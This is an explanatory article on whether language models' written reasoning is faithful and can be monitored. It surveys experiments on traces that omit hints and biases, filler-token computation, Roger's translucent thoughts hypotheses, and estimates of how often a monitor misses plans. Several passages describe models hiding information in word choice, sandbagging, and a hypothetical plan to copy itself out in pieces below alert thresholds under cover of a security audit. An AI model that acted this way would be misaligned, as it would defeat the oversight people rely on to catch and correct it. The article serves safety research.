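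The danger follows from what the raters can see. They mark down a trace in which the model writes that it will copy itself. A model that gives up the plan earns a better score, but so does a model that keeps the plan and stops mentioning it. The training signal is identical in both cases. This is the complaint Lanham had about RLHF on answers, moved back one stage. A filter avoids the problem as long as nobody uses its alarms to change the model. A developer who retrains after every alarm until the alarms stop is doing the same thing more slowly. (Researchers have since run experiments on how models respond to this kind of pressure.)

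A commenter argued that even if developers never grade the reasoning, rewarding correct conclusions gives the model an incentive to let its reasoning drift away from human language. The model would do better by packing more into each token than people do and by expressing things people don't normally put into words, such as the many fuzzy correlations that language models pick up. A developer could penalize text that is statistically unlike human writing, but that would reward the appearance of human reasoning, and the same words could take on other meanings.

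Stuhlmüller strongly agreed with Lanham's direction and described it as similar to Ought's bet on supervising process. The main difference he saw was that Lanham had left open whether developers might train a whole chain of reasoning for its end result, which Ought was avoiding. Ought aimed for authenticity through factored cognition, in which steps don't share the larger context. He argued that this enforces completeness and causal responsibility, because a step can use only what earlier steps pass to it. He also expected it to scale to more complex tasks than a single trace that grows only at the end.

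Ought was already building tools for inspecting reasoning in this form. When its software worked out whether the study in a paper used a placebo, and which one, it recorded every substep as a function call. A developer could inspect any step's input and output to find where things had gone wrong. But because the steps are separate, one that receives only a single paragraph of the paper may miss a sentence elsewhere that settles the question, the same problem Byrnes's auditor had with the aeroplane bolts.

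### What readable reasoning might cost

Lanham acknowledged that each of her conditions might be impossible to meet. The commenters were more interested in whether anyone would accept the loss in performance. One argued that a model that has to spell out its reasons will lose to one that doesn't, because many decisions are easier to make than to justify. The commenter called this a "legibility penalty" and exempted fields like mathematical proof and programming, where people can check the result without knowing where the idea came from.

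The same commenter thought imitation would limit models in a less obvious way. Human text mostly contains one person's reasoning at a time, so a model might never combine what it knows about two distant fields. Someone answered that training data includes plenty of conversations, and that a prompt could set up a debate between an economist and a historian on the causes of the Second World War. The reply was that the model would then combine their knowledge only as well as those two people would, and people are not very good at taking in each other's expertise. The original comment had already suggested training on the reasoning of teams as a partial remedy.

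Another participant agreed that there would be a performance penalty and thought history supported this view: readable components such as chain of thought can improve the best current systems, but in the long run a bigger network trained end to end performs better. The participant hoped that mathematics and programming might be enough, because so much economic activity is now remote and written that AI could transform the world without mastering fields where reasons are hard to state. A fusion reactor controller would perform much worse if it had to explain its decisions in English, but AI hadn't been succeeding at physical control anyway.

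That guess about where written reasoning would help first has held up fairly well. DeepSeek's R1 made its gains on problems whose answers a program can check. R1 is weaker evidence about oversight, because DeepSeek trained it by rewarding correct answers, which was expected to make the language drift.

After joining the AI company Anthropic, Lanham grew more worried that other methods would compete with written reasoning. Writing out reasoning lets a model use more computation on harder questions, but a new technique might do the same without producing readable text, and her research would then be of little use. She still thought it worthwhile for a few people to bet that the current approach would continue, since no specific alternative looked more likely.

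### Harm that the model never thinks about

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, started the longest argument under the post. He took up the comparison between advanced AI and a second intelligent species by considering how people drive other species to extinction. People hunt some species to extinction, but he guessed that in more than 99% of cases they change an environment for their own reasons, as they did with the insecticide DDT, and the animals die as a side effect. An AI that designs a fusion generator or builds a vast amount of computing hardware could do the same to people. Its reasoning might contain no hostile thoughts, because it would hardly be thinking about people. To raise an alarm, the overseer would have to predict the consequences of a very complicated plan without help from the reasoning trace.

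Overseers could ask the model whether its plan would kill many people. Wentworth called this a patch for one case, because a plan could destroy what people value in countless other ways and nobody would think to ask about all of them.

Lanham replied that her proposal was meant to stop models from reasoning in ways people disapprove of, and that Wentworth's scenario didn't depend on such reasoning. Many other dangers would remain even if the research succeeded completely. Transparent reasoning might help with some of them, but her argument for the proposal didn't rely on that.

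Another commenter suggested extending the plan to cover side effects by having many models, of different sizes and with different training and prompts, look for harm in a proposal. The commenter argued that these models would find it hard to conspire if they also had to reason in text and could communicate only in text. Wentworth answered that asking an AI which questions to ask amounts to asking it what to do, which is safe only if that AI is already aligned. He thought coordination between models was a lesser problem than the lack of any training signal for reliably good answers. Human raters make systematic errors, and a system trained on their ratings learns to exploit those errors. He also cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument, from a list of reasons to expect disaster, that training against the bad thoughts an overseer can read also trains against the overseer's ability to read them. Lanham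 gave a similar warning.

Wentworth conceded that having the model imitate people gets around the lack of a training signal, but only up to a point. A future model might be able to write the alignment solution he would publish in 2035 if he already had most of the pieces. If he didn't, the missing pieces wouldn't be in its training data.

Another commenter proposed training a model on many examples in which it should think about human welfare, hoping it would come to care about people in general. Wentworth gave this about a 10% chance. The commenter was more optimistic, and thought written reasoning gave developers a fairly good way to shape how a model thinks as well as what it does.

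## Do models use the reasoning they write down?

Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tried out her plan to edit reasoning traces and published the results in July 2023. Two months earlier, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues had described a way to detect unfaithful reasoning without editing the trace.

### Biases missing from the trace

Turpin's team gave models tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems for language models, and added something to the prompt that should not have affected the answer. In one version, the prompt contained worked multiple-choice examples whose correct answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. The researchers then compared the model's accuracy with and without the bias on questions where the bias favoured a wrong answer. If accuracy falls and the bias never appears in the model's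 trace, the trace has left out something that affected the answer.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) report a drop of 4.7 percentage points from the "always (A)" pattern when the model reasoned step by step. They add that essentially none of the traces that they or Turpin's team checked mentioned the bias. Turpin's team also found that models wrote plausible justifications for answers biased against certain demographic groups, without mentioning the groups as a reason.

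A later forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, interprets this experiment as refuting the naive picture in which the question produces the trace and the trace alone produces the answer. Refuting that picture does not show that the trace has no effect. A model that leans towards (A) might look for reasons to choose (A), write them down and then follow them. Its trace would be incomplete but still partly responsible for the answer. To test whether the trace affects the answer, researchers have to alter the trace.

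### Four ways to tamper with a trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a 175-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to be a helpful assistant. The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks, and the researchers sampled 100 reasoning traces per question, most of them three to six sentences long. They designed each test to detect one way a trace could mislead, and didn't treat any test as proof of faithfulness.

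The simplest test is to cut the trace off after each sentence and ask the model for its answer. In the library problem, the model might have to answer after only "Ten shelves hold 240 books." If the model doesn't use the trace, its answer will be the same wherever the cut comes, even with no text at all. The full trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

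In another test, a separate model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning to make it wrong, and the tested model continues from there. If the tested model didn't use its written reasoning, its answer would stay the same. In one AQuA problem, 30% of the people in an imaginary country own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The altered reasoning said 20% instead of 24%. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

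The researchers summarised both tests with a number between 0 and 1, roughly the chance that tampering at a random point in the trace changes the answer.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Effect of cutting short | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
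| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied most on its written reasoning in the tasks where it did worst without it. LogiQA is unusual because the answers depended on the reasoning even though it barely improved accuracy, so a model can evidently follow its own reasoning without benefiting much from it.

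The other two tests check whether traces that do affect the answer help in ways a reader can't see. In one, a language model rewords the reasoning without seeing the question. If the original wording encoded extra information, rewording would remove it and accuracy would fall. Accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly every task, so the tested model probably wasn't hiding information in its phrasing. The test could still miss information encoded in something that rewording preserves, such as the order of the steps.

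The last test replaces the trace with a row of dots. Each extra token gives the model another forward pass, so the text might help only by allowing more computation that the model never writes down. In that case, dots should help too. They didn't help on any task, and long rows of them slightly reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA.

That result no longer holds for the strongest models. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites experiments by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require linking three facts. Nobody had trained the model to use filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports gains for Qwen3-235B on synthetic tasks, although they depend heavily on the type of filler, the prompt and the task. Some models can therefore do useful work behind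 text that has nothing to do with the problem. (How much work filler could support in theory is a separate question.)

### Bigger models, easier sums

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. To save computing time, they measured only how often the answer changed when the model reasoned first. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. Models below 13 billion gained little or nothing from reasoning on these tasks, and were probably too weak to use it.

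To control the difficulty, the researchers then gave the models sums with two, four, eight or sixteen numbers. Larger models were more likely to give the same answer with and without reasoning, and each model was more likely to do so on easier sums. This is probably because a capable model can answer an easy question without writing out its reasoning, so the reasoning doesn't change the answer.

Lanham had suggested in 2022 that smaller models might reason more authentically, and this result supports her. Her team recommended choosing a less capable model where a faithful explanation is important. That advice is awkward for overseers, who worry most about the most capable models. But the sums show that the difficulty of the task matters too. A large model that ignores its written reasoning when adding two numbers may need it when adding sixteen.

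### Answering each part in isolation

Ought had expected a model to depend more on its written steps if each step had a separate context. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this with a model that shared its base with Anthropic's Claude 1.3. One of their questions was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. In their "factored decomposition", the model first writes subquestions, such as when each band formed. It answers each one in a fresh prompt that doesn't contain the original question. It then receives the original question again with the answers, 1996 and 2004, and makes its choice.

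The researchers compared this with an ordinary trace and with a halfway version, in which the model writes and answers its subquestions in a single context. They used 1,200 questions from four benchmarks.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that change after a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
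| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Separate contexts made the model rely more on its written steps and reduced the effect of the suggestion. As with Selection-Inference, the suggestion could still influence which questions the model asked and how it interpreted the answers, which may be why some of the effect remained.

Answering subquestions in separate contexts was less accurate than writing an ordinary reasoning trace. The model scored 79.7% with worked examples but no reasoning, and separate contexts kept only about a third of the ordinary trace's gain over that score. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the rest of the problem, then repeated them when it got no useful answer.

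The middle column of the table shows that writing subquestions in one context made answers much more sensitive to mistakes in the written reasoning, but also more vulnerable to a suggestion that the model never mentioned. A model can rely heavily on written reasoning that omits an important influence, so sensitivity to mistakes doesn't show that the reasoning is complete.

### Hints that reasoning models don't mention

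Reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write much longer traces than the models of 2023. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether these traces are also more complete. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a suggestion from the user and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, they checked whether the model acknowledged it. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that left the hint out were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so a trace's length is not evidence that it is complete.

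Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. The models acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. When the hint was a suggestion from the user, the models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time on average. The rate can depend heavily on the kind of hint. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

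These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement, such as whether a passing remark about "the given answer" qualifies. Three ways of classifying Young's 10,276 cases produced rates up to 12.9 points apart, so it would be risky to conclude from the higher figures that models have become more honest since Chen's study.

Researchers also disagree about what it proves when a trace doesn't mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such a trace can still be faithful. It applies a version of Lanham's filler test to traces that failed the hint test, and counts a trace as faithful if replacing it with dots changes the answer. Both tests can be right about the same trace, because text that affected the answer can still leave something out. Lanham's 2022 standard required that the text affect the answer and that it leave nothing out.

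### Easy answers and hard ones

Many of these questions are easy enough for a strong model to answer at once. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) investigated when DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS settle on an answer. They trained small networks, called probes, to predict the final answer from the model's internal numbers partway through a trace. They also had another language model judge whether the partial text pointed to an answer yet. If the probe can predict the answer but the second model can't find one in the text, the first model has in effect already chosen while still writing as if it were undecided.

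On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probes did well from the start, long before the reader could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes and the reader both started near chance and improved together. The gap between their rates of improvement for R1 was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the harder questions GPT-OSS wrote some of its reasoning after settling on an answer. Larger models in the R1 family also tended to settle earlier than smaller ones, much as Lanham and colleagues had found with an older generation of models.

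An early answer can also influence what the model writes later. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes probes that detect a model's answer before it starts writing its reasoning. Shifting the model's activations in the direction the probe identified changed the answer far more than equally large shifts in unrelated directions.

A single trace can contain both necessary and idle steps. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, score each step by slightly changing its numbers and asking for the answer immediately afterwards. They record how much the change affects the probability of the model's original final answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too:

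score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

On MATH, over 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, scored 0.005 or less. The researchers call such steps decorative, but that label may be wrong for some early steps. Right after "Ten shelves hold 240 books", the model may still be so far from the answer that changing 240 hardly affects the probability of 279, even though later steps use that number. Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and lost little accuracy, but the steps they kept may have contained results that depended on the deleted ones.

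Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that overseers can rely on a trace much more when the model needs it to reach the answer, because the model then has trouble leaving the relevant work out. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested this claim on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their simple hint put a wrong answer in a tag next to the question, while their complex hints made the model calculate the wrong answer. For example, the model had to number the letters from A = 0, add X (23) and D (3), and divide the sum by 4. The remainder is 2, which points to (C).

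All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance, often without mentioning them. GPT-5.5 followed the hint silently 38 percentage points more often than it would have picked that answer without a hint. With complex hints, silent following fell to about chance for most models. Opus 4.8 still followed the complex hints fairly often, but it almost always wrote out the calculation.

This supports the claim, but the experiment can't show why a model ignored a complex hint. The model may have been unable to decode the hint without writing out its reasoning, or having to reason about the hint may have made it less inclined to follow it.

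Which problems are easy or hard also varies by model, so overseers would need to test each new model separately. Another hint required finding the remainder when a product like 4,657 × 3,286 is divided by 4. Only the last two digits of each number affect the remainder, so a model that uses this fact can skip most of the multiplication. Being able to write out its reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on these problems by 44 to 56 points, but raised Opus 4.8's by at most 12.

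Models usually wrote out the calculation even when they didn't need to. This helps overseers, but Dhoot and colleagues warn that such behaviour could disappear if training penalised what a monitor sees.

### What a necessary trace can leave out

A model can need its trace and still omit something important from it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, had open-weight models diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient, including age, sex and laboratory values. They removed one fact at a time and sampled at least a thousand traces with and without that fact. To ensure the model needed the trace, they looked at cases in which it gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time when it had to answer immediately.

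From the two success rates they calculated the smallest share of correct answers that the fact must have influenced:

*R* = (success rate with the fact − success rate without it) / success rate with the fact

Suppose the model is right 50% of the time when the prompt gives the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. *R* is then 0.2, so sex must have contributed to at least a fifth of the correct answers. If the traces are complete, sex should appear as a relevant factor in at least a fifth of them.

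For Qwen3-8B, *R* averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry called "query on thyroxine". The model almost never presented either as a reason for its diagnosis.

Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model reasons openly about everything else and adds a fact such as the patient's sex in a quick final step. They took traces written without the fact and found the point where the model settled on an answer. They then inserted the fact into the prompt while keeping the internal state of the trace fixed. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence seems to have come earlier, through small shifts in reasoning that the model needed.

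The researchers tested only harmless tasks and models with up to 31 billion parameters. They suspect that traces become reliable once a model has to devote many consecutive forward passes mainly to what an overseer is looking for. Decoding a complex hint plausibly requires this, but a patient's sex can bias a diagnosis without it.

### From exam questions to dangerous plans

Most of these experiments use exam questions rather than the deception and power-seeking that worried Lanham, and the models in them had no secret plan to protect. Even the hard questions are far easier than planning an undetected escape from a company's servers. Such a plan is more likely to need written steps, which supports her proposal.

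But a dangerous decision can be simple. Bürger and colleagues give the example of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test for dangerous abilities. The wrong answers do no harm in themselves, but the overseer needs to know why the model gave them. The decision to fail may take very little computation.

The available tests can show that a model ignores its text or fails to mention an influence that researchers planted or removed, but they can't rule out an influence that nobody thought to test. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that no gold-standard measure exists when the model's true reasoning is unknown. Researchers have built tasks in which the output reveals what the model must have computed, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026)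 cautions that the results may not apply to other tasks. Bürger's method also gives only a rate across many traces and can't identify which ones left something out, whereas the filter Lanham proposed would have to judge one action at a time.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks overseers may not need complete traces. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR treats the trace as a scratchpad that helps a model with long chains of reasoning or planning, and judges it by whether it contains enough for developers to monitor the model. This is a lower bar than Lanham's standard of authenticity, and METR's experiments suggested that traces might meet it.

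## What do the translucent thoughts hypotheses claim?

Lanham wanted researchers to test whether overseers could trust a model's written reasoning, and to build models that passed such tests. Roger thought the way language models compute might give overseers much of the protection this would offer anyway, at least against the most dangerous plans. He first argued this in his November 2022 post on GPTs thinking "in plain sight", by comparing language models with the human mind.

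### Thinking in plain sight

Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Roger claimed that a forward pass, which is hard to inspect, roughly corresponds to System 1, and a chain of thought to System 2. He also claimed that people who read a human-level GPT's chain of thought will be able to understand how it does complicated tasks, as long as the model has only learned to predict the next token. He warned that models trained with RLHF will get around this kind of supervision.

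Roger drew on the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene to describe human deliberation as a loop in which intuition produces a thought, the brain broadcasts it to all its parts, and the next thought builds on it. A language model's sampling loop works in much the same way, and both loops allow many more steps in a row than a single intuition or a single pass through the model. As evidence, Roger noted that writing out steps greatly helped Minerva with quantitative questions, which people also answer badly by intuition. By contrast, he thought the best translators work entirely by intuition, and he knew of nobody who had improved a model's translations with a chain of thought.

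An adult can easily deceive a group of five-year-olds, but Roger thought this would be extremely hard if the children could read all the adult's thoughts from the beginning, because they would notice the first one about fooling them. He expected a purely predictive GPT to be in the adult's position. To hide a plan in its text, the model would need a reason to hide it and a code to hide it in. Human text contains very few examples of such codes, so the model would have to work out both for itself. That would take many steps, which it could only carry out by writing, so its first reasoning about hiding the plan would be in readable text, before it had a code.

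Roger therefore expected such models to become good at AI alignment research before they could plot in a single pass. Overseers could have the first AGI (artificial general intelligence) work on alignment while they read its reasoning. If it occasionally wrote about murdering them, they could restart the generation. If it did so often, they could shut it off and use the transcripts to persuade governments to stop anyone from building AGI.

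One commenter complained that Roger drew strong conclusions from a loose analogy. Roger replied by restating the argument without comparing models to the brain. He assumed that advanced deception takes at least a thousand serial steps, while a model with a chain of thought can do human-level AI research with fewer than a thousand steps in each pass. He argued that a chain of thought helps the model because people put useful information into the text it imitates, and that it would be surprising if the model also happened to store information there that people can't read. One objection to this was that a system able to do AI research might hide messages well enough to fool its readers without doing anything very advanced.

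Another commenter doubted that human readers would always recognize a dangerous plan. A very capable model might use dense ecological jargon about restoring populations to their natural balance to describe a plan to kill nearly everyone, and poorly paid checkers might not notice. Experts could study every sentence, but waiting for them would make the model much less useful. A reply posted about two years later suggested that experts read only a small random sample of the model's reasoning, along with its reasoning in tests designed to tempt it into misbehaving. A cheaper, weaker model would screen the rest and pass anything suspicious to the experts.

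### Three hypotheses and a probability of 20%

In March 2023 Roger replaced the analogy with three hypotheses about the first AGIs, by which he meant the first systems able to automate all cognitive tasks. In *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, he makes these claims:

- Developers will build the first AGIs around large language models.
- One forward pass is too short for such a model to work out an effective plan to defeat humanity.
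- The models will handle complex tasks by writing in English, for example on scratch pads or in prompts to one another.

An AGI with a language model at its core can have other parts, such as a vision model or a search program like DeepMind's AlphaGo. Roger expected the language model to make and evaluate plans. Vision systems are bad at this, and search programs can't do it for the real world. He conceded that language models had not looked promising five years earlier, and that something else might overtake them within the next decade.

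Roger's claim about a single forward pass depends mainly on the number of layers, which he expected to stay below 2,000 until 2030. It also depends on training not giving the model a habit that works as well as a plan. Roger accepted that a model could learn simple habits such as flattery. But he argued that a takeover requires specific actions, such as hacking millions of devices in a coordinated way and manipulating certain key people, and that training would not reinforce such a habit because a model gets no reward for carrying out the first 1% of the plan. He saw a possible exception in an AI that was extremely good at hacking, which might defeat humanity using only the habits GPT-2 used to write a science-fiction story about an AI takeover.

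The claim about English text depends on what models learn from human writing. It also assumes that designs that skip the text will not outperform designs that use it.

Roger gave the three hypotheses together a probability of around 20%, on the condition that AGI arrives before 2030. He called them "likely", apparently in the sense that people should prepare for them, but he also gave reasons why each one was "still likely to be wrong". If they were independent and equally probable, each would need a probability of about 58%, which is hard to reconcile with "likely to be wrong". They are probably not independent, though, because the first AGIs would be more likely to think in text if they had language models at their core.

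### Why "translucent"

In November Roger had described the thoughts of purely predictive models as "transparent". The hypotheses also cover models that developers have fine-tuned in other ways, and he thought fine-tuning could lead a model to pack its text with information that people can't read. For example, a model might write a sensible plan for testing a company's servers and use its choice of synonyms to record which passwords worked, without a reader noticing.

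Roger used "English" to mean any language with a lot of available human text. The model has to use this language at least a little in its intermediate steps. He admitted that the definition was fuzzy. If a reader could understand only small parts of the scratch pad, he would not call the AI's thoughts translucent.

### What a safe system would look like

Roger sketched one system that would be safe if the hypotheses held. A language model reads a task and prompts other models to do parts of it, and these prompt further models. They can also use tools to search, read files or recognise images. All the models communicate in English that contains exactly the information a person would get from reading it.

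An oversight system monitors the text that models pass to one another and flags important passages for people. When a task is critical or the AI system does something new, several independent teams inspect each piece of text before the next model receives it. If the AI system comes up with a new concept, it pauses until the overseers understand what the concept means and where it came from. If the overseers find a problem, they discard the text and have the model try again.

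In this sketch, each model is too weak to plan an escape from supervision on its own, and the models can't plan one together without the overseers reading about it. Some bad behavior would remain. For example, the system might tell users what they want to hear without ever thinking about it in text, so people would have to avoid asking it questions such as whether they are right to launch a nuclear strike.

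Roger doubted that a system built with more powerful models and the alignment methods of the time would work like this. He wrote that AIs with translucent thoughts "are not safe by default" and gave two reasons. The text might hide information, especially after reinforcement learning, and nobody had an oversight system that could summarise the exchanges of thousands of models, pick out the passages and tasks that mattered, recognise new behaviour, and almost never miss a dangerous plan.

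To deal with hidden information, Roger suggested altering the text as it passes between models. This would reduce performance somewhat but might put a provable limit on how much hidden information a model could pass to itself. He also suggested adjusting models in ways too weak to teach them to encode and decode such information. For instance, a developer could have a model write several answers and keep the best, which changes none of its weights. For oversight, he wanted methods for grouping similar behaviours and text classifiers that could learn from very few examples of dangerous plans.

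Roger thought it would be easier to check thoughts than actions, because an overseer who reads a plan doesn't have to predict its effects on the world. That is true of harm the model has thought about, but not of cases like Wentworth's fusion generator, whose designer never considers the people it will hurt.

Despite these gaps, Roger preferred translucent systems to what he saw as the most likely alternative, opaque systems optimised with reinforcement learning. He wanted some of the money and talent being spent on better RLHF and larger models to go into networks of language models instead.

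### Dropping two of Lanham's conditions

Lanham's standard of authentic reasoning has three properties. Roger kept only the requirement that reasoning be straightforward, meaning that the text hides no crucial information. He dropped completeness and causal responsibility.

Completeness would require a model to write out every important step, even steps it could do in one pass. Roger expected this to severely limit the model's power on many tasks, and nobody had defined what counts as a step. He also thought causal responsibility would be hard to enforce. Human text is full of wrong justifications, and a model's output depends on context and style as well as on stated reasons. A model that imitates such text can easily give reasons it did not use.

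Roger argued that a lack of transparency is fatal only when the task is very complicated, like finding a plan to defeat humanity. If a model can't do such a task in one pass, skipping steps or inventing explanations on other tasks does little harm. He replaced Lanham's two conditions with the computational claim that, on extremely hard tasks, the model can't skip all the relevant steps and must use at least some that it has written down. Invented explanations would still cause false alarms, which he was willing to accept.

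The model from earlier that looks after a company's servers could answer the question about the library books by working out 279 in one pass, then writing a multiplication it hadn't used. By Lanham's standard, that multiplication would be inauthentic. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Anthropic's summary of its 2023 experiments, confirms that models sometimes ignore their written reasoning.

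Now suppose the model tries to copy itself to an outside machine without anyone noticing. It has to find out which accounts can send data out, what the logs record and how large a transfer triggers an alert. Then it has to split the copy into pieces below that size and schedule them. Each step uses the results of earlier ones. If the plan is too long for one pass, the model has to write some of it down, and an overseer who reads it can stop the transfer. In this case, Roger is right that the fake multiplication doesn't matter.

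But suppose the company has also asked the model for a security audit. The model accurately lists the same accounts, logs and limits as weaknesses for the company to fix. It needs this text for its plan and uses it, but leaves out its intention to exploit the weaknesses itself, an intention that may take very little computation. The traces in Bürger and colleagues' medical experiment left out the influence of a patient's sex in a similar way. Roger's condition guarantees that some relevant steps appear in the text, but not that they include the ones an overseer needs to see to recognize the plan.

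Roger could answer that the plan must depart from the audit at some point, because deciding when to send the first piece and what to do if someone notices would not be part of an audit. There is also some evidence that models are bad at leaving things out on purpose. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reports that models often fail when told to keep certain information out of their chain of thought. The speaker also repeats Roger's inference that sufficiently complicated computations will have to pass through written text, and concludes that overseers will be able to monitor them. The audit case casts doubt on that conclusion, since the overseer reads everything the model had to write and still misses its purpose.

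Other harmful acts need no text. The *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists a 2026 paper by Woodruff and colleagues, with a note that frontier models solve three-minute problems about half the time without a chain of thought. Planning to defeat humanity presumably takes longer than three minutes, but many lies don't. Roger's argument does not cover those lies, and he didn't claim it did.

### How often an overseer can miss a plan

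Even if every dangerous plan appears in the text, the overseer still has to notice it. Roger estimated in a footnote how reliable the overseer would have to be, imagining a system that starts out producing one deceptive plan an hour and runs for ten years, with an overseer who misses one plan in a million.

If the system never improves, it produces 10 × 365 × 24 = 87,600 plans. The chance that at least one gets through is

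1 − (1 − 0.000001)^87,600 ≈ 0.084

or about 8%, which matches Roger's figure of 0.08.

Roger then supposed that developers learn from each plan they catch, so that the gaps between plans grow by 1% each time, from 1 hour to 1.01 hours, then 1.01² hours and so on. The total length of *n* gaps is (1.01^*n* − 1) / 0.01 hours, which reaches 87,600 hours, or a decade, when *n* is about 680. About 450 of the plans come in the first year, and by the end of the decade a new one appears roughly every 36 days. With only 680 plans, the chance of missing at least one falls to about 0.07%. Roger gives 0.0006, or 0.06%, apparently because he rounded down.

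The same calculation for less reliable overseers shows how much depends on the miss rate:

| Plans missed | Chance of a miss in ten years, no learning | Chance with 1% longer gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | almost 100% | 7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 58% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8% | 0.07% |

The calculation assumes that the miss rate stays the same while developers retrain the system on the plans they catch. Lanham had warned that such training can teach a model to hide its reasoning. If each caught plan made the next one 1% more likely to slip through, as well as delaying it by 1%, the two effects would cancel out, and the chance of a miss over ten years would return to about 8%. By the end of the ten years, the overseer would be missing almost one plan in a thousand.

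The formula also assumes that misses are random and independent. A real monitor is likely to have blind spots, and a system that has found one could exploit it repeatedly.

### Safety from prediction, and safety from separate roles

Roger compared his hypotheses with two other proposals for using language models safely. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) bases safety on what a model predicts. It treats a language model as a predictor of what would appear in its training data, and a prompt as evidence about the world that produced the data. If the prompt shows a researcher starting a project and asks for the results a year later, the model has to predict what the researcher did in between. People might get the results of long research projects this way from a model that only predicts and has no aims of its own.

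The danger is that the model may predict the results as another AI would have written them. If that AI would be malign, an accurate prediction of its text could be malign too. The user therefore has to choose prompts that make a human author likely. Hubinger and colleagues also applied this to written reasoning. They accepted that a chain of thought lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve in one forward pass. But they argued that people can trust the chain only if they believe the model is predicting a trustworthy reasoner and understand what sort of reasoner it is predicting in each pass.

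Roger thought a model imitating a malign AI would still have to do its difficult plotting in text, where an overseer could read it. Hubinger and colleagues couldn't rely on this, because their framework allowed for predictive models of any level of power. Roger worried that reinforcement learning would encourage hidden messages, whereas Hubinger and colleagues worried that it could lead a model to try to achieve things in the world instead of predicting. Roger considered the two approaches compatible, and thought Hubinger and colleagues' approach left more room for "armchair thinking".

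In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler proposed dividing a large task among separate roles. People give a goal to models that generate many plans, most of them never used. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and help people choose one. Separate systems then carry it out in small steps, with limits on time and money, while others monitor the results. The plans have to be in a form that the systems carrying them out can interpret, and the critics can reject any that are badly explained. Drexler allowed that arbitrarily capable models could fill any of these roles. He expected the separation to make imperfect alignment less dangerous, because a flawed planner still has to get its plans past the critics and can't carry them out itself.

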